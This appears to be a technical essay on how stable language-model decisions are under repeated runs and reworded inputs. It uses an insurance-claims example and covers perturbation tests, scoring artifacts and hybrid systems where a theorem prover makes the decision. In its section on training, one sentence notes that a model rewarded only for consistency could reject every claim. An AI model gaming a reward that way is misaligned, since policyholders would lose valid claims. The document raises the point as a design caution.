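Suppose the insurer runs batch-invariant kernels on hardware that never changes, so every letter gets the same decision however often the clerk submits it. The near-ties remain, but the server resolves each of them in the same direction every time because the rounding is the same. If the policyholder mistypes "pneumonia", however, the model receives different tokens and computes different numbers from the first layer on, and the change can be far larger than a rounding error. Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same decision for the mistyped letter, because they ensure the same output only for the same input.

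In Subramanian's repeat test, which kept the two responses in the same order, the five decision models changed two of 247 decisions. He also reversed the order on the full set of 350 items, which has no bearing on which response is better. Among the strongest models in the study, between 7.7% and 12.9% of the verdicts changed.

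## The same question in other words or another layout

Swapping the order of two options, as Subramanian did, is one of the cleanest perturbation tests, because the order has no bearing on which response is better. Variations in real letters are harder to test. One policyholder may write "sibling" where another writes "sister", or use a list instead of a sentence. An evaluator who imitates these variations has to make sure that each new letter still describes the same claim.

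### Building a perturbation test

The evaluator produces one or more variants of each case in a set. The table shows the usual kinds of change, applied to the letter about the sister's pneumonia and the cancelled flight to Lisbon.

| Change | Example | Possible change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I called off my trip because my sister had fallen ill" | Drops the date and the diagnosis |
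| Synonym | "sibling" for "sister" | None here, but "unwell" for "ill" may fall short of what the policy requires |
| Layout | Dates and places in a list | May hide which event came first |
| Option order | "Not covered or covered?" | None |
| Typing error | "pnuemonia" | None here, but a wrong digit changes a date or an amount |
| Name | Porto for Lisbon | None, unless the policy treats the two places differently |
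| Number | A fare of €900 instead of €400 | May exceed a limit in the policy |

Changing a number in the question often changes the correct decision. The evaluator then has to work out the correct decision for each variant and compare accuracy, because a system that repeats its old decision could be wrong.

A program with fixed rules can alter the layout or the option order without changing the meaning. Paraphrases need to be checked for changes in meaning, and a language model can do this by comparing each one with its original, while people read a sample of the pairs. Both need the policy as well as the letter, because the policy determines which details matter.

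The evaluator then runs the system on the originals and the variants and counts the changed decisions. That count includes decisions that would have changed anyway, so the evaluator also has to send the originals again unchanged. Here are invented results for two systems, each tested on 1,000 claims with one paraphrase per claim:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differ between two identical runs | 1% | 7% |
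| Decisions that differ between original and paraphrase | 6% | 9% |
| Excess due to the wording | 5 points | 2 points |

Most of B's changes have nothing to do with wording, so B looks more sensitive to wording than A only if the first row is left out. More repeatable arithmetic would remove those changes but would do little for A. The two-point effect of wording on B is also uncertain. With 1,000 claims, the margin of error is roughly ±2.4 points, so wording may have no effect on B.

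The number of runs has to match too, so a test with five paraphrases needs five repeats of the original wording for comparison. Many tests use several paraphrases and count a claim as changed if any of them gets a different decision. If a system returns the rarer of two answers 5% of the time, whatever the wording, two runs will differ on 9.5% of claims, but an original and five paraphrases will show at least one difference on 26.5%. An evaluator who subtracted one figure from the other would attribute 17 points of chance variation to the wording.

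On a server with batch-invariant kernels, the baseline is zero. A more informative baseline there is the effect of a change no reader would notice, such as an extra space at the end of the letter, because it can still change the result when two options are nearly tied.

### Formats, names and numbers

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested layout alone. They wrote a grammar in which each field of a prompt has a label, a separator and a slot for text, as in `Passage: ... || Answer: ...`. The grammar turns one format into others with different capitals, separators and spacing, without changing the words of the labels. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task, and kept the solved examples in the prompt the same throughout.

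The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points on one task with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. On a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 model and every number of examples. The gap remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

Ten formats are a small sample, but testing hundreds on every case would be expensive. Sclar and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that tries formats on small batches of cases, then concentrates on those that could still turn out to be the best. It uses the first half of its budget to look for the best format and the second half to look for the worst. Searching 320 formats per task this way with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 a task on average. The median gap between the best and worst formats found was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

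The prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. An engineer who compares two models using a single prompt format can therefore pick the wrong one even when the difference is statistically significant.

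*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) extended perturbation tests from the layout of mathematics problems to their content by changing names and numbers and adding irrelevant clauses. A system that works out its answers should do equally well with new numbers, but one that partly recalls a familiar problem may not. Of the three changes, irrelevant clauses are the closest to real claims, since policyholders often mention details irrelevant to the decision, such as a sister's job or a restaurant booking.

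Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, tested DeepSeek-math-7B-base, a small open model, on arithmetic puzzles in which each statement defines one quantity in terms of others. Accuracy fell as they added more irrelevant statements, up to 40. It also fell when the useful statements were not in the order needed to solve the puzzle, and the loss grew with the number of steps in the puzzle.

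### How much comes from the scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how evaluators read the answers. Many tests don't have the model write a full reply. Instead, they look up the probability it assigns to each option, such as "A" or "B", and take the most probable option as its answer. If a new template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", those probabilities are a poor guide to what it would have gone on to write. Other tests search the reply for a fixed pattern and mark any reply without it as wrong.

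Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the sensitivity remains under better scoring. They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates with different instruction wording and answer formats. They then scored the same tasks again by giving another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the full reply, and asking it whether the reply was right.

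On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates with probability scoring and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent. Its average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini made almost no difference.

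A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the scoring program accepted equivalent forms of the correct answer, and it measured about as little variation as the judge did. The problem is therefore crude scoring programs, and an insurer can write a better one.

This is a serious objection to the early results on formatting, because Sclar and colleagues mainly used probability scoring. Their other method, which checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, was also rigid and produced even larger gaps. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models and did not rescore those experiments, so we can't tell how much of the 76-point gap would have remained.

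Some effect of the template remains in the paper's own data. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of these 300 questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong, and on the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. Results were uniform for 88% of the questions from SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

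Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. Agreement across 12 wordings is certainly a strict test, and a policyholder writes only one letter. A fairer figure for that purpose is how often two templates picked at random would disagree. It follows from Fleiss' kappa, which they also report:

$$1-\bar P=(1-\kappa)(1-P_e)$$

With only two outcomes, right and wrong, $1-P_e$ is at most one half. Their combined kappa of 0.81 therefore means that two templates disagreed on at most 9% of questions. For GPQA Diamond, with a kappa of 0.67, the limit is 16%. Disagreement at these levels is much less alarming than a swing of dozens of points, but it is still too much for an insurer with thousands of claims.

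Individual answers again changed more than the average did. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, yet 14% of the sampled questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. That figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. However, some of the changes may have nothing to do with the templates. Hua and colleagues relied on greedy decoding to keep outputs fixed, which is not enough for a hosted model such as GPT-4.1-mini, which produced half the checked answers.

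An evaluator can correct a scoring error later, but in a live decision system the program that reads the model's reply affects the decision itself. If the program looks for the word "covered" and the model writes "the insurer should pay this claim", the policyholder gets no money even though the model was right. The insurer also cannot use the judge from this study as it stands, because that judge was given the correct answer.

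### Paraphrases and fixed wrappers

Even with clean scoring, the result depends on which kind of change the evaluator tries. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026), a preprint from the company Confidential Core AI, compares two kinds on the same task. Four models read single conditions from laws and company rules and labeled each one as checkable by a program or as needing judgment. For example, a program can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is adequate. Because there are only two labels, a flip is easy to recognize without a judge.

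For the first test, Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, paraphrased the conditions and checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The second test avoided this problem by using a program instead of a model to put fixed, neutral wording around each condition. Rhodes ran both tests on borderline conditions, on which the four models had originally disagreed, and on clear ones, on which they had agreed. A flip means that a model labeled at least one variant differently from the original condition.

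| Model | Paraphrase, 134 borderline | Paraphrase, 48 clear | Wrapper, 172 borderline | Wrapper, 60 clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

On borderline conditions, GPT-4o had the lowest flip rate under paraphrase, and that rate was not significantly above its rate on clear conditions. Under the wrappers, GPT-4o had the highest flip rate and Claude Sonnet the lowest. The choice of most stable model therefore depends on whether the evaluator tests with paraphrases or wrappers. The wrappers were probably not just a harsher test, since Sonnet flipped about half as often under them as under paraphrase.

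Rhodes attributes GPT-4o's apparent stability to its strong bias toward one label. GPT-4o labeled 82% of the conditions from regulatory texts as judgment, so paraphrasing rarely changed the label, but the wrappers did. Studies that report a flip rate should therefore also report the share of each outcome.

The clear conditions show how often rewording changes the label on easy cases, but they are not a baseline of identical runs. Rhodes repeated the original labelling months later with the same instructions. GPT-4o gave the same label on 97.2% of conditions, Opus on 99.0% and Llama on 99.4%, so chance variation is small. But the repeat mixed easy and hard conditions and compared only two runs, so subtracting its rates from those in the table would not give the exact effect of the wording.

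Rhodes also reworded the instructions, where a single edit affects every case. Rewriting the definition of the two labels as a procedure, with the same criterion, changed between 6.6% and 16.3% of the labels, depending on the model. Longer instructions with eight worked examples led the models to agree on many regulatory conditions they had previously labeled differently, and 58% of these new unanimous labels were correct. When Rhodes used eight other, equally correct examples, 76% were correct, and about a third of the conditions on which the models came to agree were different ones.

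Testing with one kind of perturbation is therefore not enough to certify a system. An insurer has to test the kinds of change that its claims and software will produce, including policyholders' spelling errors, text rearranged by web forms, and edits to the prompt.

### Agents and hurried customers

Most of the models in these tests are at least two years old. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from the spring of 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The researchers used 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks and dropped the other 24 because they contained errors.

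They ran every task five times unchanged and gave the agents five paraphrases of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In two other tests, they made the agents' software tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned. They scored each change with their capped ratio of accuracy with the change to accuracy without it.

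Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists scores for paraphrased requests from 0.76 to 0.96. They average 0.86, compared with 0.97 for failing tools and 0.95 for changed data formats. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and has a paraphrase score of 0.90 would solve about 72% of the paraphrased tasks. The cap at 1 lowers all scores slightly, because runs that score above 1 by luck count as 1. It probably explains little of the loss from paraphrasing, since the other two tests have the same cap and their averages are still close to 1.

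Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when instructions are paraphrased. This may be partly because their simulated failures were mild. A fault occurred in 20% of tool calls, but the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. The chance that a call still failed was $0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3$, or about 2%. Paraphrasing causes a real loss either way, but the contrast would probably shrink if more calls failed permanently.

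Accuracy is a poor predictor of how well an agent handles paraphrases. The agent with the highest paraphrase score, 0.96, solved only half of its tasks, while the most accurate agent, which solved 80%, scored 0.90. The newest models were generally only modestly better than their predecessors.

The type of task seems to matter more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Among the eight agents with the best overall robustness on each benchmark, the lowest paraphrase score was 0.84 in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 0.70 in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a different web search and take the agent further off course with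 every step. Insurance claims also allow few valid actions, but even a slight misreading can change the decision on a claim close to the edge of a rule.

The paraphrases were not always faithful. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its variants mentions France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In an example of stronger rewording, a customer's three checked bags become "a few bags with me", three in total, which an agent could take to include hand luggage. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the filter they describe removed only formatting debris and very short variants. Such errors can raise or lower a score.

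The agents' decisions also varied when the same task was repeated unchanged. Their outcome consistency averaged between 0.55 and 0.87, where 1 means no variation. Over five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the results split three to two. Even the most consistent agent must therefore have had mixed results on roughly 14 to 20% of tasks. The paraphrase score compares only average accuracies, so it can't show whether the tasks whose results changed after paraphrasing were already unstable.

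### Training on variants

A developer can also try to make the model less sensitive by training it on several versions of each question with the same correct answer. Yao, Cen and colleagues did this with two small Llama models of one and three billion parameters. Their method, MEND, splits a puzzle into statements, shuffles them, and inserts statements about quantities the solution doesn't use. The researchers then train the model on both the original puzzle and these variants.

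Without such variants, the three-billion-parameter model learned to depend on the order of the statements. After training on two- and three-step puzzles whose statements always came in the order needed to solve them, it solved 99% of new two-step puzzles in that order, but did much worse when the statements were shuffled or reversed. With MEND it did well in every order. Training on more varied solutions to the same questions helped only slightly, which suggests that the model needed variety in the questions. A different method, paraphrasing each question several times and taking a majority vote, helped with shuffled puzzles but made the results worse on puzzles in the original order.

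The evidence covers only small models and puzzles generated from fixed templates. Yao, Cen and colleagues left paraphrases for later work because they are harder to produce systematically. Given GPT-4o's results under paraphrases and wrappers, a developer shouldn't expect training on one kind of change to protect against another.

Shuffling sentences is also riskier with letters than with puzzles. The statements in a puzzle mean the same in any order, but reversing "I booked the flight. My sister fell ill." suggests that the illness came first, and a policy may exclude illnesses that began before the booking. Training data for claims must therefore be checked for changes in meaning, as perturbation tests are, or the model will learn to ignore differences that matter.

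The training data must also include the correct answer. A model rewarded only for giving the same decision on every version of a letter could earn the full reward by rejecting every claim. MEND avoids this by pairing each variant with the right answer, but an insurer copying the method needs a large set of past claims whose decisions it trusts.

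## How a symbolic solver changes the variation

The goal of training is to make the model reach the same decision on every version of a letter. In a hybrid system, a solver makes the decision instead of the model.

### From a letter to a proof

In Peer and Stabinger's insurance system, the formalized policy consists of a vocabulary and a set of rules. The vocabulary contains types of things, such as persons, and predicates, such as `relative` and `sick`. Each predicate comes with a definition in ordinary language, because a policy may, for example, exclude cousins from "relatives". Every rule has the form

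$$\forall x_1,\dots,x_n:\ (C_1\vee\dots\vee C_k)\rightarrow G$$

Each $C$ is a list of conditions that must all hold, and $G$ is an outcome such as "covered". The outcome follows if at least one list is complete. A simplified rule for the cancelled trip to Lisbon would be

$$\forall x,y:\ \text{relative}(x,y)\wedge\text{sick}(x)\wedge\text{cancelled}(y)\rightarrow\text{covered}(y)$$

The model extracts facts from the letter by first listing the people in it, `SISTER` and `HOLDER`. It then goes through the predicates one at a time and writes down the facts it finds: `relative(SISTER, HOLDER)`, `sick(SISTER)` and `cancelled(HOLDER)`. It leaves out Lisbon, Monday and the spelling of "pneumonia" because no predicate covers them.

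The system passes the rules and facts to a theorem prover such as Microsoft's Z3, together with the statement that the claim is *not* covered. If these can't all be true at once, the claim is covered, and the prover can list the rules and facts that prove it. If they can all be true, the claim is not covered, and the prover returns a counterexample.

Under this test, if the model leaves out a fact, the prover may fail to find a proof and the policyholder may lose a valid claim, but an omission can't turn a rejection into a payment. Contradictory facts can, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including coverage. A hybrid system therefore needs a check for contradictions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes one in VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When extracted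 values conflict, a model rereads the patient's record and proposes the smallest correction consistent with the record.

Handing the last step to a program became popular in 2022. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short Python program for each word problem and let the Python interpreter compute the answer. They also replaced one number in each of a set of school problems with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when the model wrote out its reasoning and calculated the answer itself, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so the main problem was the arithmetic.

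*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from arithmetic to logic. Its model translates each problem into facts, rules and a query, passes them to a solver suited to the type of problem, and uses any error messages to repair the translation. In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), models translate premises into first-order logic for the theorem prover Prover9.

### Rules written once or for every case

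These three early systems have to formalize every problem from scratch because each test problem comes with its own premises. An insurer has one policy and thousands of claims, so it can choose between formalizing each case from scratch and using a fixed rule base.

When the model formalizes the rules anew for each case, it may count cousins as relatives in one run and exclude them in the next, or forget a condition. The decision can then change even though the model extracted the same facts, and two neighbours with identical claims can be judged under different rules. Peer and Stabinger object that a model that formalizes rules at runtime can also invent rules or write ones that are trivially true.

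With a fixed rule base, this variation can occur only before the first claim is processed. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes such designs as a limiting case, in which the possibility of variation ends before the system runs. The variation returns if anyone repeats the formalization, because the model may write different rules the second time. An insurer should therefore store the approved rules and edit them when the policy changes, rather than generate them again. Any mistake in the stored rules will affect every claim in the same way, but an expert has to find and correct it only once.

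### From changed facts to changed decisions

Let $F$ be the facts that the model extracts in one run and $F'$ the facts it extracts in another. If the rules are fixed and the solver is deterministic, the decision is a function $g$ of the facts alone. Equal facts then give equal decisions, so the decision can change only if the facts do:

$$P\big(g(F)\neq g(F')\big)\ \le\ P(F\neq F')$$

The flip rate is therefore at most the rate at which any fact changes. Only facts that the rules use count towards that rate. If there are $n$ of them, and each differs between runs with independent probability $d$, then

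$$P(F\neq F')=1-(1-d)^n$$

The same bound holds for a reworded letter, with $d$ as the probability that the rewording changes a fact. Under per-case formalization, the function $g$ can change too, so the bound needs an added term for the probability that the model writes different rules.

Suppose a rule requires ten conditions and each fact independently differs between runs 1% of the time. If a claim meets all ten conditions in the first run, a change in any of them reverses the decision in the second, so the probability of a reversal is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If the claim fails three conditions in the first run, the decision changes only if those three facts change and the other seven stay the same, which has a probability of $0.01^3\times0.99^7$, or about one in a million.

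| Conditions failed in the first run | Probability of a different decision in the second | Expected flips in 10,000 such claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 956 |
| One | 0.91% | 91 |
| Two | 0.009% | 1 |
| Three | 0.00009% | 0.01 |

The solver suppresses variation when a claim is far from the boundary of a rule. Near the boundary, it passes on the combined variation from all the facts. A model that decided alone and flipped its decision on 5% of claims would be more stable than this hybrid system on claims that meet all ten conditions. A low error rate is enough to produce the 1% in the example. If the model misreads each fact independently in 0.5% of runs, two runs differ on about 1% of facts.

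Decisions to pay flip more often than denials here because the rule joins its conditions with "and". If a policy instead lists ten alternative grounds for payment, denials flip more often. A claim with no valid ground then flips 9.6% of the time, and a claim with three valid grounds flips about once in a million. Tax bills are much less protected from variation, because a change in almost any amount changes the bill.

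The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the facts changing independently, which they often don't in real extraction. If the model overlooks the sister when it lists the persons in the letter, every fact about her disappears at once. Suppose the three failed conditions all depend on one ambiguous sentence, so that their facts change together 1% of the time. The decision then flips on about 0.9% of such claims, 10,000 times as often as before. The upper bound for all claims depends less on independence. Without it, the bound is $nd$, or 10% in this example.

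Models also extract some facts more reliably than others. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.66 for all questions and 0.75 for descriptive ones, such as which data a study had used. Answers that required an assessment varied more. This is only one document, and the score compares wording, so two answers with the same content can still score low. But the result suggests that a predicate should record whether a doctor admitted the sister to hospital rather than whether her illness was serious.

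### Which differences need a solver

A hybrid system with a fixed rule base differs from a model that decides alone in several ways. Any of these differences could make the hybrid's decisions more stable, and most of them don't require a theorem prover.

| Difference | Why it could help | Is a solver necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed vocabulary | The model can't invent new categories | No, a form with fixed fields also works |
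| Short outputs | Two runs have fewer chances to diverge | No |
| No long chain of generated reasoning | A changed word can't grow into a different argument | Something else has to combine the facts |
| Rules read once | The reading of the policy stays the same | No, people can write a checklist for the model |
| Many texts give the same facts | Changes in wording disappear before the decision | Any program that uses only the facts will do |

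Some models that choose from a few options are highly repeatable without a solver, as were most of the decision models in Subramanian's repeat test. *ProbeID* (2026), a study of how to verify the identity of the software tools that agents use, tested a language model that picked a tool from a short list. Each of 900 cases was sent three times to one busy server at temperature zero, and the model never changed its choice, so the study's own deterministic method was no more repeatable. In Peer and Stabinger's experiments, the accuracy of a model that answered without reasoning also barely varied between runs, though it was much lower than the hybrid system's.

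Restricting the output doesn't always make it reproducible. Mandl and colleagues cite Dhage's measurements of agents that carry out regulated tasks. Forcing the agent to use a particular tool, limiting it to fixed states and validating its output had mixed effects on reproducibility. Most configurations became fully reproducible only after Dhage added a check of the agent's plan before it could call any tool.

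The strongest case for a solver is that, once the facts have been extracted, it follows the rules every time, while language models still apply them badly. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with two prompting methods. Given verified facts about each patient and a policy for handling missing information, the models reached the decision the policy required in only 69 to 72% of cases. When the researchers also applied the policy to each missing value in advance, leaving the models only to combine the results, agreement was still only 71 to 81%.

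Writing the facts in formal notation doesn't seem to help unless a program also processes them. Olausson and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the model wrote the logical formulas and then drew the conclusion itself. It generally did no better than a model that answered directly. When the theorem prover Prover9 drew the conclusion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 96.4% and 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of artificially generated logic problems, each with a majority vote over ten samples.

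Both experiments measured accuracy rather than how often decisions changed, so neither shows how much stability the solver adds. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give the same stored facts repeatedly to a model and to a solver, and count how often each one's decision changed.

For many insurance rules, the program could be a few lines of ordinary code that check whether ten facts are true. A full solver is worth the extra work when the problem requires searching through many combinations. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found that solvers helped greatly with puzzles that require repeated backtracking, but that GPT-4o did better alone on problems that needed only a few steps of deduction. Both a solver and ordinary code satisfy the bound on the flip rate if they are deterministic.

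### When the solver is not repeatable

Solvers use rules of thumb to decide what to try first, so the order of the input can determine how long a proof takes. This matters little unless the operator sets a time limit. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) shuffled the statements in problems from software verification and a solver competition, and timed two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on 60,000 variants. It classed a problem as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished only some of the variants within the limit. Between 0 and 9% of randomly chosen problems were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the problems. The share reached 29% among problems chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them.

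The bound on the flip rate assumes that the decision depends only on which facts the model extracts. The order of the facts can also affect the solver's result, and the model may list the same facts in a different order on the next run. A program can remove this variation by sorting the facts and standardizing their names before passing them to the solver. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) found that rewriting equivalent inputs into a common form made solvers significantly more stable. Sorting doesn't help if a busy server slows a proof past its time limit, but this can be avoided by limiting the number of solver steps instead of seconds.

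A solver can also give up before its time runs out. Some solvers limit how deep they can go in applying a general rule to the results of earlier applications. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) showed that the depth count can depend on the order in which the solver explores the branches of a proof, so a trivial edit can turn a successful proof into "unknown". A new way of counting, included in Z3 since version 5.0, reduced such changes by 94% on a set of problems known to be unstable. If an insurer's software treated "unknown" as "not covered", it would reject valid claims for reasons unrelated to the policy. The software should treat "unknown" as an abstention and send the claim to a person.

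The number of solved problems, like average accuracy, can hide this instability. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), a language model guided Z3 through 1,015 hard problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. Three runs at temperature zero solved 685, 692 and 692 problems. Only 602 problems were solved in all three runs and 762 in at least one, so the outcome varied between runs for 160 problems, or 16%. The experiment doesn't separate variation in the model's guidance from variation in the solver.

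A prover can run forever on some problems because first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can settle every question in it. If the vocabulary includes a function such as "the mother of", a prover can form the mother of the holder, the mother of that mother, and so on without end. Peer and Stabinger avoid this by allowing names such as `SISTER` but no functions that build new objects from old ones. A claim then involves a finite number of objects, so the prover will eventually finish.

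A problem can also have several valid solutions. Suppose a policy accepts either a doctor's letter or a hospital record, and the claim includes neither. A solver may list the letter as missing for one version of the input and the record for another. The assumptions that VERDICT lists for a decision can vary in the same way. Repeating the same input with the same version of Z3 reproduces the list, but reordering the input or updating Z3 may change it. The eligibility decision stays the same because it depends only on whether a solution exists. A decision that is itself one of the solutions, such as an appointment date, could change as well.

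Most of these problems are unlikely to affect a modest set of insurance rules. Evans and colleagues found no instability when they tested randomly chosen problems from one type of program analysis. Z3 solved those problems in about a second on average. The language model that supplies the facts is a much more likely source of changed decisions.

### Errors before the solver

A solver can only work with the translation it receives. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one. Olausson and colleagues give two examples from logic problems. In one, a rule applied to persons, but the model never stated that Harry was a person, so the prover couldn't derive that he had learned something from a book. In the other, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover couldn't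 derive that the man was German. Syntax errors prevented 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by the much smaller StarCoder+ from running.

Such errors can outweigh the benefit of exact reasoning. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, tested a hybrid system on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote down relevant facts and rules, a second small model translated them into code, and the solver Clingo derived the answer. The system got 54.5% of the questions right. Llama2-7B alone got 60.6% right using chain-of-thought, in which it wrote out its reasoning and drew its own conclusion.

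Chen traced the loss to the translation by elimination, since both methods gathered facts in the same way and Clingo is deterministic. Only 1.5% of the questions went unanswered, too few to explain a gap of six points, so the translation must also have produced code that ran but had the wrong meaning. For example, one premise gave a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", and Clingo could not compare them.

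The argument is plausible but not conclusive. A model that draws its own conclusion can use knowledge it never wrote down, while Clingo can use only the premises it receives. Part of the gap may therefore come from incomplete premises, even if the translation was accurate. Both scores are also fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Code that runs is not necessarily correct. Chen's system blocked any token that would break Clingo's grammar. A version without this constraint left 17.8% of questions unanswered and got 48.5% right. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, as seems likely, the unconstrained version was right on 59% of the questions it answered and the constrained version on 55%. The constrained version scored higher overall because it answered more questions. The two versions also used different models for the translation, so the constraint may not have caused these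 differences.

Stronger models make fewer translation errors, but adding a solver still doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* compared VERDICT with a hybrid system that writes new solver code for every case, and with methods in which the model decides directly. All used GPT-5-mini and were tested on 363 patient-trial pairs. VERDICT scored 0.83 on F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches. The best direct method scored 0.78, and the other hybrid system scored 0.70.

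VERDICT's decisions differed from the official judgments in 59 of the 363 cases, and misread text caused only ten of these disagreements. In 31, the patient's record lacked information needed to apply the trial's criteria, and VERDICT made a different assumption about it than the official judges did. The policyholder's letter lacks similar information if it never mentions whether her sister was already ill when she booked the flight.

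## Insurance claims decided by a theorem prover

Peer and Stabinger published ATA (Autonomous Trustworthy Agents), an insurance system, in October 2025. They measured its repeat stability and perturbation stability.

### One claim from letter to verdict

Suppose the policyholder writes that her sister came down with pneumonia on Monday, so she cancelled the flight to Lisbon that she and her friend Marta had booked in March. Her policy covers cancellation when a close relative falls ill, unless she already knew of the illness when she booked.

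Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the policy into predicates and rules before any claim arrives. Some predicates are goals, meaning possible outcomes, and a policy may need one for cancelled trips and another for medical emergencies. With $\text{known}(x)$ for "the policyholder knew of $x$'s illness when booking", the rule for this claim is

$$\forall x,y:\ \text{relative}(x,y)\wedge\text{sick}(x)\wedge\text{cancelled}(y)\wedge\neg\text{known}(x)\rightarrow\text{covered}(y)$$

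When the letter arrives, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash processes it with built-in reasoning switched off. It identifies `SISTER`, `MARTA` and `HOLDER`, then records that the sister is a relative, that she is sick, that the holder cancelled, that Marta was a travelling companion, and that the holder did not know of the illness in March. Each predicate has its own request, so an expert can redefine `sick` without changing the request for travelling companions, but a change in the list of persons can still affect every predicate about them.

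The prover Z3 finds that the rule and four of the facts contradict the negated goal, $\neg\text{covered}(\text{HOLDER})$, so the claim is covered. It returns the rule and those four facts as the reason and leaves out the fact about Marta. An insurer can use these lists to send some decisions to a person, for instance every decision whose proof depends on a serious injury.

If the letter doesn't say when she booked, the model has no basis for recording that she didn't know. The verdict is then "not covered", although the sensible response would be to ask her when she booked. If the letter is vague, the model might record that she didn't know for one wording but not for another, and the decision would change.

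### Three sets of claims

Peer and Stabinger set the temperature to zero and ran the same claims repeatedly. They compared ATA with Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding alone, with and without its built-in reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions and the standard deviation between runs. ATA used the rules Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, without human corrections.

| Method | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
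|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone, no reasoning | 50.98 ± 0.55 | 60.67 ± 0.0 | 76.09 ± 0.0 |
| Flash alone, with reasoning | 65.88 ± 1.18 | 73.13 ± 1.9 | 91.5 ± 0.35 |
| ATA | 72.94 ± 0.0 | 74.00 ± 0.0 | 88.64 ± 0.0 |

The paper lists 130 travel claims, 240 electronics claims and 230 dental claims, but the scores don't fit these numbers. A score that is the same in every run must equal a whole number of claims divided by the number tested. For travel, 72.94% is 62 out of 85, and no other test size up to 130 produces it. The two constant scores for electronics fit only a test of 150 claims. No single test size fits the two constant scores for dental, so the two methods were probably scored on slightly different sets of claims. Peer and Stabinger don't mention splitting the data or give the number of runs. They may have used the untested claims to develop their prompts.

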